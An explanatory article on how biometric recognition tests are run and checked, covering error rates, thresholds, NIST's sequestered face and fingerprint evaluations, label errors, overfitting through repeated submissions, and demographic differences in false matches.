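# Reproducing biometric test results when the data or the system is closed

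## What does it take to check a biometric test result?

Biometric recognition is the automated recognition of people from physical and behavioural characteristics, such as the face, fingerprints, iris or voice. Border agencies use it to compare travellers with their passports, and police forces use it to look for wanted people in a crowd. All of these systems make mistakes, and buyers, regulators and the public learn how often from performance tests, in which a laboratory, a university or the vendor runs the system on a set of samples and counts the errors.

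Outsiders often cannot repeat a biometric test. The laboratory may be unable to release the samples because they are pictures of real people's faces and fingers, and the vendor may not let anyone inspect the software. This is a problem when results conflict. Two independent teams tested a facial recognition system that Essex Police use, both at the same setting. One found that it recognised about 89% of the people it should have, while the other found about 51%.

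### From two samples to a yes or no

A biometric system starts with a sample, such as a photograph of a face. Software extracts features from the sample. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Vocabulary* (2022), the international standard for the field's terms, defines features as numbers or labels used for comparison. In a fingerprint system, these may be the coordinates of the points where ridges end or fork. When a person enrols, the system stores the features, or sometimes the whole sample, as a reference. Later it takes a new sample, extracts features in the same way, and computes a similarity score between the two sets. If the score reaches a chosen value, called the match threshold, the system reports a match.

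Two photographs of one person never give identical features, because pose, lighting and expression change. Two strangers may also look alike. The scores of same-person pairs and different-person pairs therefore overlap, which leads to two kinds of error. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of different-person comparisons that the system wrongly accepts as matches. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of same-person comparisons that it wrongly rejects.

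An invented example shows how the threshold links the two. Suppose a tester makes twenty comparisons, each scored from 0 to 100. Ten compare a person with themselves and score 91, 84, 77, 73, 68, 64, 59, 55, 48 and 39. Ten compare strangers and score 62, 51, 46, 41, 37, 33, 28, 22, 17 and 12.

| Threshold | Same-person pairs rejected (FNMR) | Stranger pairs accepted (FMR) |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 1 of 10 (10%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |
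| 50 | 2 of 10 (20%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| 60 | 4 of 10 (40%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| 65 | 5 of 10 (50%) | 0 of 10 (0%) |

The software is the same in every row. No threshold removes both errors, since the pair of strangers at 62 outscored four of the genuine pairs. Where to put the threshold depends on which mistake is worse. *An Introduction to Evaluating Biometric Systems* (Phillips, Martin, Wilson and colleagues, 2000) contrasted a cash machine, whose owner mostly wants to avoid annoying real customers, with the door of a secure area. Either error rate means very little without the other, and the paper also pointed out that systems become hard to compare when their developers report results at different false-alarm rates.

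### One comparison or many thousands

In verification, a person claims an identity and the system compares the new sample only with the reference for that identity. In identification, the system compares the new sample with many references and returns those that score high enough, which may be none. Live facial recognition is identification against a watchlist, the stored images of people the police want to find.

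Searches need their own error rates. The true positive identification rate (TPIR) is the share of searches for people who are on the list that return the right person. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for people who are not on the list that return someone anyway. The two rates have different denominators, so neither can be calculated from the other. A note in ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), the main international standard for such tests, wrongly gave TPIR as one minus FPIR until a correction in September 2024. TPIR is one minus the rate of missed identifications.

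A search against a longer watchlist is more likely to produce a false alarm. If a single comparison between strangers produces a false match with probability f, and the comparisons are independent, then a search of N references produces at least one false match with probability 1 − (1 − f)^N, which is close to N × f while that product is small. With f at one in a million, a list of 1,800 gives a false alarm in about 0.18% of searches, and a list of 180,000 in about 16%.

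The same is largely true of real figures. *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports a test by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute. The laboratory ran the product on video of 401 volunteers, who together had made nearly 4,000 walks past police cameras, and used a watchlist of 180,000 images.

| Threshold | TPIR | False alerts | FPIR, list of 180,000 | FPIR expected for a list of 18,000 |
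|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 48 | 1.20% | 1 in 830 |
| 50 | 91.7% | 21 | 0.52% | 1 in 1,900 |
| 55 | 89.3% | 7 | 0.17% | 1 in 5,700 |
| 60 | 86.7% | 2 | 0.05% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 63 | 83.1% | 0 | 0.00% | below 1 in 20,000 |

The laboratory calculated the last column, assuming that a list one tenth as long produces one tenth of the false alerts and that TPIR stays about the same. The "1 in 5,700" at threshold 55 therefore depends on those assumptions and on seven alerts, which involved only three volunteers. The TPIR column is based on far more data, because almost every walk contributes a success.

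### Repeat, reproduce, replicate

Researchers talk about repeating, reproducing and replicating a result, but they disagree on what these words mean. In metrology, the science of measurement, a result is repeatable if the same operators get it again within a short time, using the same procedure and instrument in the same place. It is reproducible if different operators get it again in a different place with a different measuring system. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) instead defines reproducing as getting consistent results from the original data and code, and replicating as answering the same question with new data.

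Computer scientists once used "reproduced" and "replicated" the opposite way from other fields. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which awards badges to papers whose results others have confirmed, swapped its definitions in 2020 to match those fields, as *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) explains. It left older papers unchanged, so the meaning of a badge depends on its version number.

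From here on, repeating a test means that the same evaluator runs the same system on the same data again. Reproducing a result means that another party obtains it from the same system and the same data. Replicating a result means that another party tests the same claim with new data. Secrecy hinders reproduction the most, because one organisation has to give another both the system and the data.

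The names of the errors are also unsettled. In *Best Practices in Testing and Reporting Performance of Biometric Devices*, Mansfield and Wayman (2002) found that wrongly matching a sample to somebody else's record was called a "false acceptance" in writing on access control but a "false rejection" in writing on large identification databases. A person applying for a benefit claims *not* to be in the database already, so a false match causes that claim to be rejected. Wayman was still describing such clashes in 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Standard biometrics vocabulary matters, ISO standard update coming*. The terms FMR and FNMR avoid this confusion because they refer to the comparison, not to the person's claim.

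### Three kinds of test

Whether anyone can repeat a biometric test depends on its design. Phillips and colleagues sorted these tests into technology, scenario and operational evaluations, and ISO/IEC still uses these categories.

A technology evaluation runs software on stored samples. Mansfield and Wayman called its results repeatable because the database is fixed. In *Fundamental issues in biometric performance testing*, Wayman, Possolo and Mansfield (2010) listed four conditions for this: the software must be deterministic, the way of using the data must be prescribed, hardware limits must not interfere, and the tester's bookkeeping must be flawless. Under those conditions, a second laboratory would also get the same numbers. They added that laboratories generally cannot share their databases, and that a second laboratory cannot build an equivalent one because nobody can recreate the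 conditions of the original collection.

In a scenario evaluation, recruited volunteers use a complete system, including the camera or scanner, in a mock-up of its intended setting. Phillips and colleagues held that such a test cannot be repeated, only attempted again under similar conditions. Mansfield and Wayman were a little more optimistic, saying that repeatability depends on how tightly the tester controls the scenario. Two tests at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States support the more pessimistic view. In 1991 Sandia tested a device that recognises people by the shape of the hand and found that both error rates were 0.2% at a threshold of 100. Two years later, it tested a nearly identical device at the same threshold, and both error rates were 5%. The manufacturer asked for an explanation, and an internal enquiry found that one volunteer had been trying out odd hand placements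 without telling anyone. According to Wayman and colleagues, this one person's behaviour had raised both rates by a factor of 25, and Sandia withdrew the second report.

An operational evaluation measures a system in real use, on whoever happens to turn up. Its conditions cannot be recreated, and the tester often does not know whether the system's decisions were correct. When a system controls a door, people wrongly refused entry may complain, but a wrongful admission leaves no trace because the person admitted will not report it. Watchlist searches have the same problem when the cameras fail to recognise a wanted person, who walks on unnoticed.

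The police video that the National Physical Laboratory used avoids part of this difficulty. In 2022 the Metropolitan Police, London's main force, sent volunteers with known identities through the crowd during five real deployments in London and Cardiff, and kept the footage. Running new software on that footage is a technology evaluation, because the summer street conditions are fixed in the recording. But the footage still samples only five days. With the same software at threshold 55, the TPIR was 84.2% on one July day in Oxford Street and 93.3% on another in Piccadilly Circus, though the mix of volunteers also differed. A team that repeated the test on a sixth day could get a result several points away from 89% even if neither team had made a mistake.

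### What a second team needs

To reproduce someone else's test result, a team needs the exact version of the software, the data with its identity labels, the settings, and the rules for counting errors. If any of these is missing, a different result has more than one possible explanation.

The version matters because we can't reliably correct a result for a change. Wayman and colleagues looked at results for four fingerprint packages on four government databases. One package did better on the first database than on the second, while another did worse on the first. They concluded that one cannot predict even whether a new package or database will improve or worsen the result.

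Identity labels record which samples come from the same person, and testers treat them as the truth although some are wrong. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has estimated about one labelling error per thousand in government databases. Wayman and colleagues worked out what this does to a perfect system. Take n samples with m true same-person pairs. Suppose the labels wrongly add j pairs of strangers to the same-person list and wrongly leave k genuine pairs off it. Software that never errs will then receive

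- a measured FNMR of j / (m + j − k), and
- a measured FMR of k / [n(n − 1)/2 − (m + j − k)].

With 10,000 samples, 5,000 true pairs and five label mistakes of each sort, flawless software shows an FNMR of 0.1% and an FMR of about one in ten million. Label mistakes raise the measured error rates of good software more than those of bad software, which may repeat them, for instance by matching twins who are labelled as one person. NIST also corrects its labels as it finds errors, so a team repeating the test needs to know which version of the labels the first team used.

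Settings include the threshold, the size and make-up of the watchlist, and how many candidates a search may return. Each vendor uses its own threshold scale, so a 55 on one product can't be compared with a 55 on another, and a vendor could change the scale between versions.

Counting rules can change a test result. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, a volunteer's walk past the cameras counted as one opportunity for recognition, even if two cameras caught the same face. Walks on which the software detected no face stayed in the total. The laboratory then computed a rate for each volunteer and averaged those rates. Suppose a volunteer walks past ten times, the software detects a face on eight walks, and it recognises the person on seven. Counting all walks gives 70%; counting only detected faces gives 87.5%. Both rates are defensible, but the first measures recognition per walk and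 the second measures recognition per detected face. Sharing the test program would remove much of the ambiguity about which rules were used. Fiumara, Salamon and Watson (2015), in *Towards Repeatable, Reproducible, and Efficient Biometric Technology Evaluations*, argued for automated evaluation software partly so that more organisations with their own data collections could run reproducible tests, which only a handful attempted at the time.

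Settings and counting rules are easy to publish, but owners hold back the data and the system. How far a result can be checked depends mostly on access to those two. In the table, a closed system is one whose code, model and training data outsiders cannot inspect.

| | Open system | Closed system |
|---|---|---|
| **Open data** | Anyone can reproduce the result, look in the code for the cause of an error, and replicate on new samples. | Anyone who can get the same version can reproduce the result by a black-box test, which sees only inputs and outputs. The cause of an error stays hidden, and so may any tuning to the published samples. |
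| **Withheld data** | The evaluator can repeat the test. Outsiders can study the software and replicate on their own samples, but cannot reproduce the published figure. | The evaluator can repeat the test while it has a working copy. Outsiders can at most replicate, and only if they can obtain the product. |

The cells in the table are less distinct than they look, because permission to run something is separate from permission to read it. *BEAT* (2018) describes a European online platform where a researcher can freeze an experiment, including its algorithms, data formats and datasets, so that others can run it again. An algorithm's owner can let others run it without seeing the source code, and the biometric samples stay on the platform.

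Keeping the data closed is sometimes better for the test itself. Phillips and colleagues wanted evaluators to publish enough detail for users and vendors to repeat an evaluation. They also wanted the test to use samples that no system had seen before, since otherwise it measures only how well a developer can tune software to a particular data set. Once an evaluator releases the samples, no later test can use them as unseen data, which is one reason NIST keeps test data sequestered (withheld from developers and the public).

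## How does a test on sequestered data work, and why is the data kept secret?

NIST runs the best-known biometric tests on sequestered data. A developer sends NIST a working copy of its software, and NIST runs it on images that the developer never sees and publishes the error rates. For years NIST called its face test the Face Recognition Vendor Test. It has since split the programme into the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation and a separate programme for other kinds of face analysis, but the procedures for taking part stayed the same, according to NIST's web page *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016, last updated April 2025).

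### From a signed agreement to a public report

A company that wants NIST to test its face recognition algorithm first signs an agreement. The agreement for one-to-many searches, NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (2021), rules out anonymous entry, and NIST publishes all results under the developer's name. The company can withdraw without a public trace only until NIST receives the software. Without this deadline, a developer could enter several times and let NIST publish only the result it liked.

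Acme then compiles its program into a library, a file of machine instructions that a computer can run but people can hardly read. NIST does not receive the source code. The library has to fit an interface in the programming language C++, which NIST publishes so that one test program can run every developer's software. *Still Face and Iris 1:1 Verification Application Programming Interface (API)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2023) specifies the functions for one-to-one comparison. One function takes images of a person and returns a template, the developer's own encoding of the features. Another takes two templates and returns a similarity score. NIST stores the templates without needing to understand them. The median time must stay below 1.5 seconds for making a template from a standard-sized image and below a tenth of a millisecond for a comparison.

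Before sending anything, Acme runs the library on validation images that NIST supplies. The validation software bundles the results into a submission package. Acme encrypts and signs the package and gives NIST a download link, as NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024) describes for a recent video test.

NIST puts the package through validation, timing, the full evaluation, report generation and publication. *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) explains that software must complete each stage before it moves to the next. If the software crashes or runs too slowly, NIST stops and asks for a repaired version. The published report gives error rates for whole datasets, for groups of people and for types of image, and NIST regenerates it whenever another developer's algorithm finishes the test.

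The process can be quick. NEC, a Japanese company, signed the agreement for NIST's one-to-many fingerprint test and submitted its software on 4 June 2026. Validation finished on 8 June and the test on 18 June, according to NIST's *FRIFTE E1N Report Card nec+0003* (2026).

### What validation establishes

Moving a program to another computer can change its output. A configuration file may be missing, or a different processor may round numbers differently and move a score across the threshold. Validation is meant to catch such changes. Acme runs its library on the validation images and records the templates and scores. NIST runs the same library on the same images and compares the results. If one pair of faces scored 0.7312 in Acme's office, NIST should also get 0.7312. If every other score and template is identical as well, NIST is running the program that Acme meant to send.

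So NIST has reproduced Acme's output, but this doesn't show that the software is accurate. A library that gave every pair of faces a score of 0.5 would produce identical outputs at Acme and NIST, but it couldn't tell people apart. Grother and colleagues warned that the validation images may not resemble the test images and are not useful for training or testing.

If NIST measures an FNMR of 0.4% on the hidden images, Acme cannot recompute it because it lacks the images, and outside researchers lack both the images and the library. NIST can repeat the test. Its agreement with developers lets it re-run earlier tests when it discovers errors but bars it from sharing the software without the developer's written permission. The execution is therefore reproducible but the accuracy result is not, and outsiders have to rely on NIST to find any mistakes in its labels or settings.

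A face test can continue after a failed validation if the developer sends a corrected version or asks NIST to proceed anyway. If NIST proceeds without a correction, the claim that it ran the software as intended is weaker.

Other rules help make the test repeatable inside NIST. Grother and Ngan (2017), in *Still Face 1:1 Verification Concept, Evaluation Plan and API*, required software to be stateless, meaning its output for a given image must not depend on which images it processed earlier. They warned that NIST would test for violations. This requirement secures the deterministic behaviour that Wayman and colleagues named as a condition for repeatable results.

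### Keeping the images in and the software fixed

A program with a network connection could send the test images to its developer, or get the answers from a larger computer elsewhere. NIST therefore forbids face recognition software from accessing anything except main memory, unless the interface explicitly allows it. If NIST detects an attempt to contact a server or open a file without permission, it stops all tests for the developer's organisation, deletes its reports, and may make the violation public.

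Images could also leak through a program's ordinary output. In NIST's one-to-one fingerprint test, a library may return a short message explaining why it failed on an image. NIST withholds any message that contains information about the image and treats as sensitive any text that a person cannot immediately read, according to its *Proprietary Fingerprint Template III Test Plan and Application Programming Interface* (2025). Otherwise a developer could hide part of a fingerprint in what looked like an error code. The one-to-many fingerprint test is stricter, and developers get back none of the data that their software generates at NIST, according to NIST's *Exemplar One-to-Many Friction Ridge Image and Features Technology Evaluation* (2025).

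The software may not learn from the test images. Grother and colleagues justified this rule by pointing out that customers almost always use an algorithm as shipped, without training it on their own data. NIST was once less strict, and its 2017 plan included a training function with a limit of twelve hours for a set of 6,000 images.

A developer can still tune its software to the test data by reading the published results, changing the software and submitting again. In the main face tests, each participant may submit one algorithm every four calendar months, though NIST reserves the right to change the limit at any time. According to the FAQ, the limit is meant to slow this tuning and save computing time. In the 2024 video test, developers could submit one algorithm, receive a report card on it, and then submit up to two more.

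NIST also restricts who can enter its one-to-many test. Singal (October 2026) reported in *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation* that newcomers must now meet a minimum standard in one-to-one verification. NIST (2019) already asked developers to demonstrate high one-to-one accuracy before entering. Because these requirements keep weak newcomers out of the one-to-many results, the average score there is a poor guide to the average product on the market.

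The fingerprint tests work in much the same way. When NIST began the one-to-one series in 2003, running developers' software offline on its own premises was a novel idea. Today's version differs from the face test in a few details:

- The minimum wait between submissions is 90 days, and in the one-to-many test it is 120 days from the completion of the last one.
- NIST rejects software that produces errors during validation, although the developer may resubmit immediately.
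- NIST publishes a checksum for every file, a short code computed from the file's contents. Anyone who later obtains the library can compute the code again and see whether it is the version that NIST tested.

The last of these would also be useful for face recognition, where product names and version numbers are often the only information a buyer has. But it helps only those who can get the library.

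### The people in the pictures

Most of NIST's test images were collected for purposes other than testing software. Grother and Ngan's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Performance of Face Identification Algorithms* describes sequestered collections of police mugshots, webcam pictures taken during detention, and photographs from visa applications. For a 2019 report on differences between demographic groups, NIST used more than 18 million images of over 8 million people.

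Publishing such a collection would expose people who had no real choice about being photographed. A mugshot in a public dataset would mark someone as arrested for as long as copies circulated, even if they were never convicted. Removing the names would not help much, because anyone with good face recognition software could match the faces to named photographs elsewhere. Blurring the faces would make the images useless for testing face recognition. After a leak, people also can't replace a face or a fingerprint the way they can a password.

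The Privacy Act also limits what NIST can do with its fingerprint test data, because it restricts what US federal agencies may disclose about individuals. Participants get no access to the protected data before, during or after the test. NIST offers them similar public or research images for preparation, but for the one-to-many test it promises in its *Agreement to Participate in Friction Ridge Image and Features Technology Evaluation* (2025) only that the validation prints have the same format as the test prints. The two sets may differ in quality and in the devices that captured them.

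Police and border officers collected the vast majority of NIST's fingerprints in the course of their work, and the quality of those prints varies enormously. NIST also uses some images from recruited volunteers. Testing only on volunteers who had agreed to publication would avoid the privacy problem, but volunteers in a laboratory would be fewer and probably more cooperative, so the test would reflect less closely the conditions in which agencies use the software.

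Some test images cannot be shared even with consent or a licence. NIST planned to test face recognition on child exploitation images, where investigators may need to identify a victim. Developers asked for samples, and Grother and colleagues replied that possessing such images is illegal in most jurisdictions. Accuracy on ordinary portraits is a poor substitute, because faces in these images can be partly covered or turned at unusual angles, which makes them harder to recognise. Only an authorised body can measure how well commercial software works on this material, and it has to do so in private.

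### How much can luck and tuning distort a result?

Privacy alone would justify withholding most of these images, but sequestering them also protects the test result. In the extreme case, a developer with the test images and labels could store the right answers and score 100%. A team can also inflate its score without intending to cheat, by trying many versions of its software on the same test and keeping the one with the best score, which is partly luck.

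The size of this effect is easy to calculate. Suppose twenty algorithms are equally good, each with a true error rate of 1%, and a tester gives each of them 10,000 independent trials. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one, is

√(0.01 × 0.99 / 10,000) ≈ 0.001, or 0.1 percentage points.

If the measured rates follow a normal distribution, the lowest of the twenty will on average be 1.87 standard errors, or about 0.19 percentage points, below the true rate. The apparent winner will therefore have a measured error rate of about 0.81%, although it is no better than the others, and on fresh data its error rate should rise to about 1%.

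| Independent trials per algorithm | Standard error (points) | Luck of the best of 20 (points) | Luck of the best of 200 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| 100,000 | 0.031 | 0.059 | 0.086 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.010 | 0.019 | 0.027 |

Using a hundred times as many trials cuts the distortion to a tenth, while testing ten times as many algorithms raises it by only about half. With public data, a team could try twenty versions in an afternoon. At one submission to NIST every four months, the team would need more than six years to submit all twenty.

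In a real test, ten photographs each of 1,000 people count as fewer than 10,000 independent trials, because someone who is hard to recognise will cause repeated errors. Luck therefore has a larger effect on the results. But every algorithm is tested on the same difficult images, and luck that affects them all equally gives none of them an advantage.

NIST's collections are so large that luck should hardly affect a headline error rate of around 1%. Luck matters more for small groups of people, where there are fewer images, and for rankings of the best systems, where the differences are tiny. NIST's *MINEX III Compliant Submissions*, as updated in November 2026, lists false non-match rates of 0.018%, 0.019%, 0.019% and 0.020% for the four best template generators in MINEX III, a test of fingerprint templates in a standard format. With a true rate of 0.019%, it would take about 1.9 million independent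 trials to bring the standard error down to 0.001 percentage points, the gap between first and second place. A buyer should probably treat all four as equal.

A large test set helps less against another kind of tuning, in which a developer learns to do well on the particular cameras and poses in NIST's mugshots. However many mugshots NIST used, the resulting score would fairly measure performance on similar mugshots but might poorly predict performance on street video.

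### Repeated submissions

The calculation above assumed that developers learn nothing from one attempt to the next. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) showed how entrants in machine learning competitions can exploit repeated public scores without looking at the data. On a test of 10,000 yes-or-no questions, for example, an entrant could submit 400 sets of random answers. About half would score slightly above 50% by chance, and the entrant would reverse the answers in the rest so that they also scored above 50%. A majority vote of all 400 sets on each question would then score about 56%, although it would be right only half the time on new questions. The best single set would score about 51.5%, so learning from the scores distorts the result roughly four times as much as picking the luckiest attempt.

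Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, has the evaluator reveal less. The evaluator publishes a new score only if it beats the best published so far by more than a fixed step, and rounds it to that step. If the step is 0.1 points and the best published error rate is 1.0%, a submission that measures 0.95% leaves the board unchanged, and its developer learns only that the improvement was too small to count. One that measures 0.83% appears as 0.8%. With k submissions and n test items, the gap between the published best and the true best is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). Because k appears only inside the logarithm, even thousands of submissions have a limited effect on this bound.

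*The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman, Hardt and colleagues, 2015) covers the broader case of an analyst who keeps asking questions of the same hidden data, basing each question on the last answer. The method compares the answer on the analyst's own training data with the answer on the hidden data. If the two are close, the analyst gets the training answer and learns almost nothing new about the hidden data. If they differ by more than a threshold, the analyst gets the hidden answer with random noise added, which uses up part of a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the evaluator needs new data. In one experiment the labels were random, so no classifier could really do better than 50%. Ordinary reuse of the hidden data produced an apparent accuracy of over 60%, while the new method reported about 50%.

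Neither remedy would fit NIST's tests easily. The reusable holdout requires results on the training data, which commercial developers usually keep private. The Ladder hides the scores of algorithms that fail to beat the best one, but an agency that has been offered the tenth-best algorithm wants to know its error rate. NIST instead publishes detailed results for each submission and makes developers wait between submissions. At three submissions a year, the 400 random attempts would take 133 years. The actual protection is weaker, because every report contains many error rates and a developer can learn from all of them.

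## What can outsiders not check in a sequestered test?

Sequestering the images protects the test but prevents outsiders from checking it for mistakes. In the talk *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026) described NIST's benchmarks as independent, large-scale, repeatable and statistically robust. NIST sells no face recognition software, so it has little reason to favor a vendor, and it runs every algorithm on the same images. But even an impartial evaluator can mislabel photographs, and a large sample can mislead a buyer if it contains the wrong kind of image.

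### Wrong identity labels

Label errors can greatly inflate a low false match rate (FMR), because one person with two identities produces many mislabelled pairs. Suppose NIST compares ten million pairs of strangers using software whose true FMR is one in a million, so it should record about 10 false matches. Now suppose police once booked a man under two names, and the test set has five photographs of him under each. The labels treat all 25 pairings across the two names as strangers. Good software will match all 25, and this one man's duplicate record will account for over 70% of the recorded errors. NIST will then record about 35 false matches, a rate of about 3.5 in a million.

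NIST has found mistakes in its own labels. In April 2019, it corrected some labels in its "wild" set, which contains photographs taken in uncontrolled conditions. It also replaced the mugshots it had used since February 2017 with a set that had much better labels, and the measured false non-match rates fell substantially (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019, *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 1*). For about two years, NIST had therefore counted some of its own labelling errors as software errors. Outsiders could not have discovered this. They also can't calculate how much the bad labels affected the results, because the new set covers 17 years of photographs, and longer gaps between photographs make people harder to recognise.

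NIST has ways of checking labels that outsiders lack. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) found in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* that American Indians had the highest false match rates in the mugshots. With one algorithm, the rate for American Indian women was 68 times the rate for white men. They considered whether label errors had contributed but discounted this because fingerprint records support the identities in that database, which outsiders cannot verify for themselves.

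In another case, the published numbers allow a rough check for label errors. Among 24 countries of birth, Somalia had the highest false match rates with almost every algorithm. For one algorithm, the rate among middle-aged Somali men was about 0.7%, or nearly 12,000 false matches in 1.7 million comparisons. The test used photographs of 1,974 of these men, with an average of 1.3 each, so a man recorded under two identities would typically add only one or two false matches. Label errors could explain the total only if a huge number of labels were wrong. NIST also rejected that explanation, partly because the rates were also high when it compared Somali faces with Ethiopian ones.

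When many algorithms are tested on identical data, the same bad labels affect them all, which protects their ranking to some extent but not the size of the differences between them. If label errors add 0.1 percentage points to every algorithm's FNMR, two algorithms with true rates of 0.1% and 0.01% will show 0.2% and 0.11%. The first makes ten times as many errors as the second but appears to make less than twice as many.

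### Do the images resemble the intended use?

A buyer who wants to know whether a NIST result applies to an airport gate or a shop camera would like to compare the test images with its own, but NIST offers only a few samples. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, last updated in December 2025, shows samples of NIST staff and people from a separate dataset called MEDS. These give an idea of the pose, lighting and cropping, but not of how many test images are blurred or badly lit.

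Two sets of photographs that look alike can give different results. For the 2019 demographic report, Grother and colleagues used mugshots to set each algorithm's threshold at an FMR of 3 in 100,000, and applied that threshold to photographs from applications for immigration benefits. Both sets contain well-lit portraits, but a few algorithms, including one from the Chinese company Sensetime, produced far more false matches than intended on the application photographs, for people from almost every country. A buyer who had seen samples from both sets would probably not have expected this.

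Images from street cameras differ much more from these portraits, and the demographic report used no surveillance video or images from the internet. Grother showed that both error rates rise as a face turns away from the camera. He also showed an image of only 32 by 24 pixels that received a high similarity score against a different person. Error rates measured on good portraits are therefore likely to be too low for poor video.

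To address this, NIST publishes separate results for different kinds of image and describes its test methods. It also advises system owners to measure their own algorithm on their own images. This is good advice, but it doesn't help anyone who has only the published results.

### People in both the training and the test data

Developers train face recognition software on large collections of labelled photographs. If people in the test also appear in the training photographs, the software may have learned to tell those people apart. Its measured error rate would then be lower than its error rate on people it has never seen. Sequestering keeps NIST's images away from developers, but a developer may have other photographs of the same people.

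Yitu, a Chinese company, submitted an algorithm whose false match rate on East Asian faces stayed near the target, which most algorithms exceeded. According to Grother and colleagues, Yitu reported in 2017 that its training data included about a billion photographs of Chinese nationals, but they did not know whether this was all of its training data. With that many photographs, some overlap with the people in NIST's test is plausible, though nobody has shown that it occurred. An overlap among Chinese people would also not explain why the algorithm did comparatively well on West African faces. Outsiders can't rule out overlap, because that would require access to both collections and a way of finding the same person in different photographs, which is itself a face recognition task with its own errors.

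Large samples limit how much an overlap between the test and training data can distort the error rate. Suppose a tenth of the people in a test were also in the training data, and the software never made a mistake on them. A true error rate of 1% would then appear as 0.9%. The overlap could be a much larger share of a small group, such as the 1,974 Somali men, so it is less likely to distort overall error rates than results for particular groups.

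### The tested program and the product on sale

NIST's agreement lets developers submit software that they neither sell nor use in production, if it is stable and follows the test plan, so the demographic report called the algorithms prototypes. A developer could submit its most accurate model and sell a faster one that makes more mistakes. If the product then did worse than the NIST result, a customer could not tell whether the cause was the software or the customer's own images.

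Outsiders also can't tell from a high score whether there is a product to buy. Singal (2026) reported in *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy’s multidimensionality* that TrueSight Laboratories, a "mystery American developer", had risen rapidly up NIST's one-to-many rankings.

People can easily lose track of the version when they talk about suppliers instead of algorithms. The 2019 demographic report named six developers with one-to-many algorithms that showed no detectable demographic differences in false positives. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* points out that these developers included suppliers to the FBI and US Customs and Border Protection. But an agency can buy from one of the six without running the algorithm that did well. Idemia, for example, had three one-to-many algorithms in that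 test alone.

Old versions can be much worse. Grother compared scores for two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Algorithms from 2024 and 2025 matched them strongly. Two 2014 algorithms from other companies failed to match them, and one gave a score so low that about 48% of pairs of strangers would score at least as high. Grother called using old algorithms a risk and advised customers to update regularly.

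NIST publishes each algorithm's name and submission date, so a buyer can ask the vendor whether the installed version is the one NIST tested. But without a checksum like those NIST publishes for fingerprint software, the buyer has to trust the vendor's answer. NIST's independence and large samples don't help the buyer verify it.

### Old software and new images

NIST's reports from different years are not always comparable. In April 2019, Grother and colleagues listed at most two algorithms per developer and retired older ones when new ones arrived. They also retired software that no longer worked or that needed a graphics processor, which NIST had stopped allowing. Results for retired algorithms remained only in older editions, many of which used the old mugshots with the worse labels.

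Suppose an algorithm has an FNMR of 1.0% in an old edition, and its successor has an FNMR of 0.5% on the new mugshots in a new edition. If bad labels contributed 0.4 percentage points to the old figure, and the two sets were otherwise equally difficult, the real improvement was only from 0.6% to 0.5%, rather than the apparent halving. NIST would have to run both algorithms on the same images to separate the effect of the new algorithm from the effect of the new test data.

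NIST may not always be able to run old submissions on a new dataset. Some old software no longer works, and NIST has agreed to use submissions only for the agreed test and for re-running earlier tests to resolve errors. Whether a new dataset is part of the agreed test is open to interpretation.

Comparisons within one edition are much safer, because every algorithm in a table has processed the same images. Grother also charted the false non-match rates of algorithms that the company Rank One Computing delivered between 2017 and 2026, and the rates fell considerably. The fall reflects better software if NIST measured all the algorithms on the same images, but if it changed the images, some of the fall could come from the data.

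### What the demographic results let readers recalculate

The 2019 demographic report covered 189 algorithms from 99 developers. Grother and colleagues found that false positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. They published over 1,200 pages of charts, and one annex charts the number of comparisons for each country (NIST, 2019). But NIST did not publish the score of each comparison, which limits what readers can do with the results.

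Readers can see the false match rate at the thresholds NIST chose. If they also know how many comparisons NIST made, they can work out the number of false matches, as in the Somali example above, but not which comparisons produced them.

| Question | What a reader needs |
|---|---|
| How many times higher is one group's false match rate than another's? | Published rates |
| Which algorithm has the lowest rate for its worst-affected group? | Published rates |
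| What would the rates be at a threshold that NIST did not chart? | Individual scores |
| Do a few people cause most of a group's false matches? | Individual scores, with a code for each person |
| Does clothing or lighting explain a high rate? | The images |

The last question came up in 2019. Most of the Somali women in the photographs wore headdresses that left only the face visible, which might have increased false matches. But the men almost never wore headwear, and their false match rates were also high. Grother and colleagues did not try to find out what caused the differences, and nobody without the images can investigate further.

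NIST's *FRTE Demographics* continues the series for one-to-one comparison. For each algorithm, it gives the lowest and highest false match rates among 50 groups, defined by five regions of birth, five age ranges and two sexes. Readers can check the ratio between the two rates, but they can't regroup the people, for example into different age ranges.

The newest charts still show large differences. The table compares an algorithm in the 2019 report with one Grother presented in June 2026. Each figure comes from comparing different men born in the same country, at a threshold meant to give about 1 false match in 33,000 overall.

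| Country of birth | Imperial 002, men aged 35–50 (2019 report) | Innovatrics 011, men aged 20–35 (2026 talk) |
|---|---|---|
| Poland | 1 in 30,000 | 1 in 24,000 |
| India | 1 in 3,800 | 1 in 3,700 |
| Mexico | 1 in 1,400 | 1 in 2,600 |
| Ghana | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 1,550 |
| Vietnam | 1 in 680 | 1 in 1,600 |
| Somalia | 1 in 150 | not charted |

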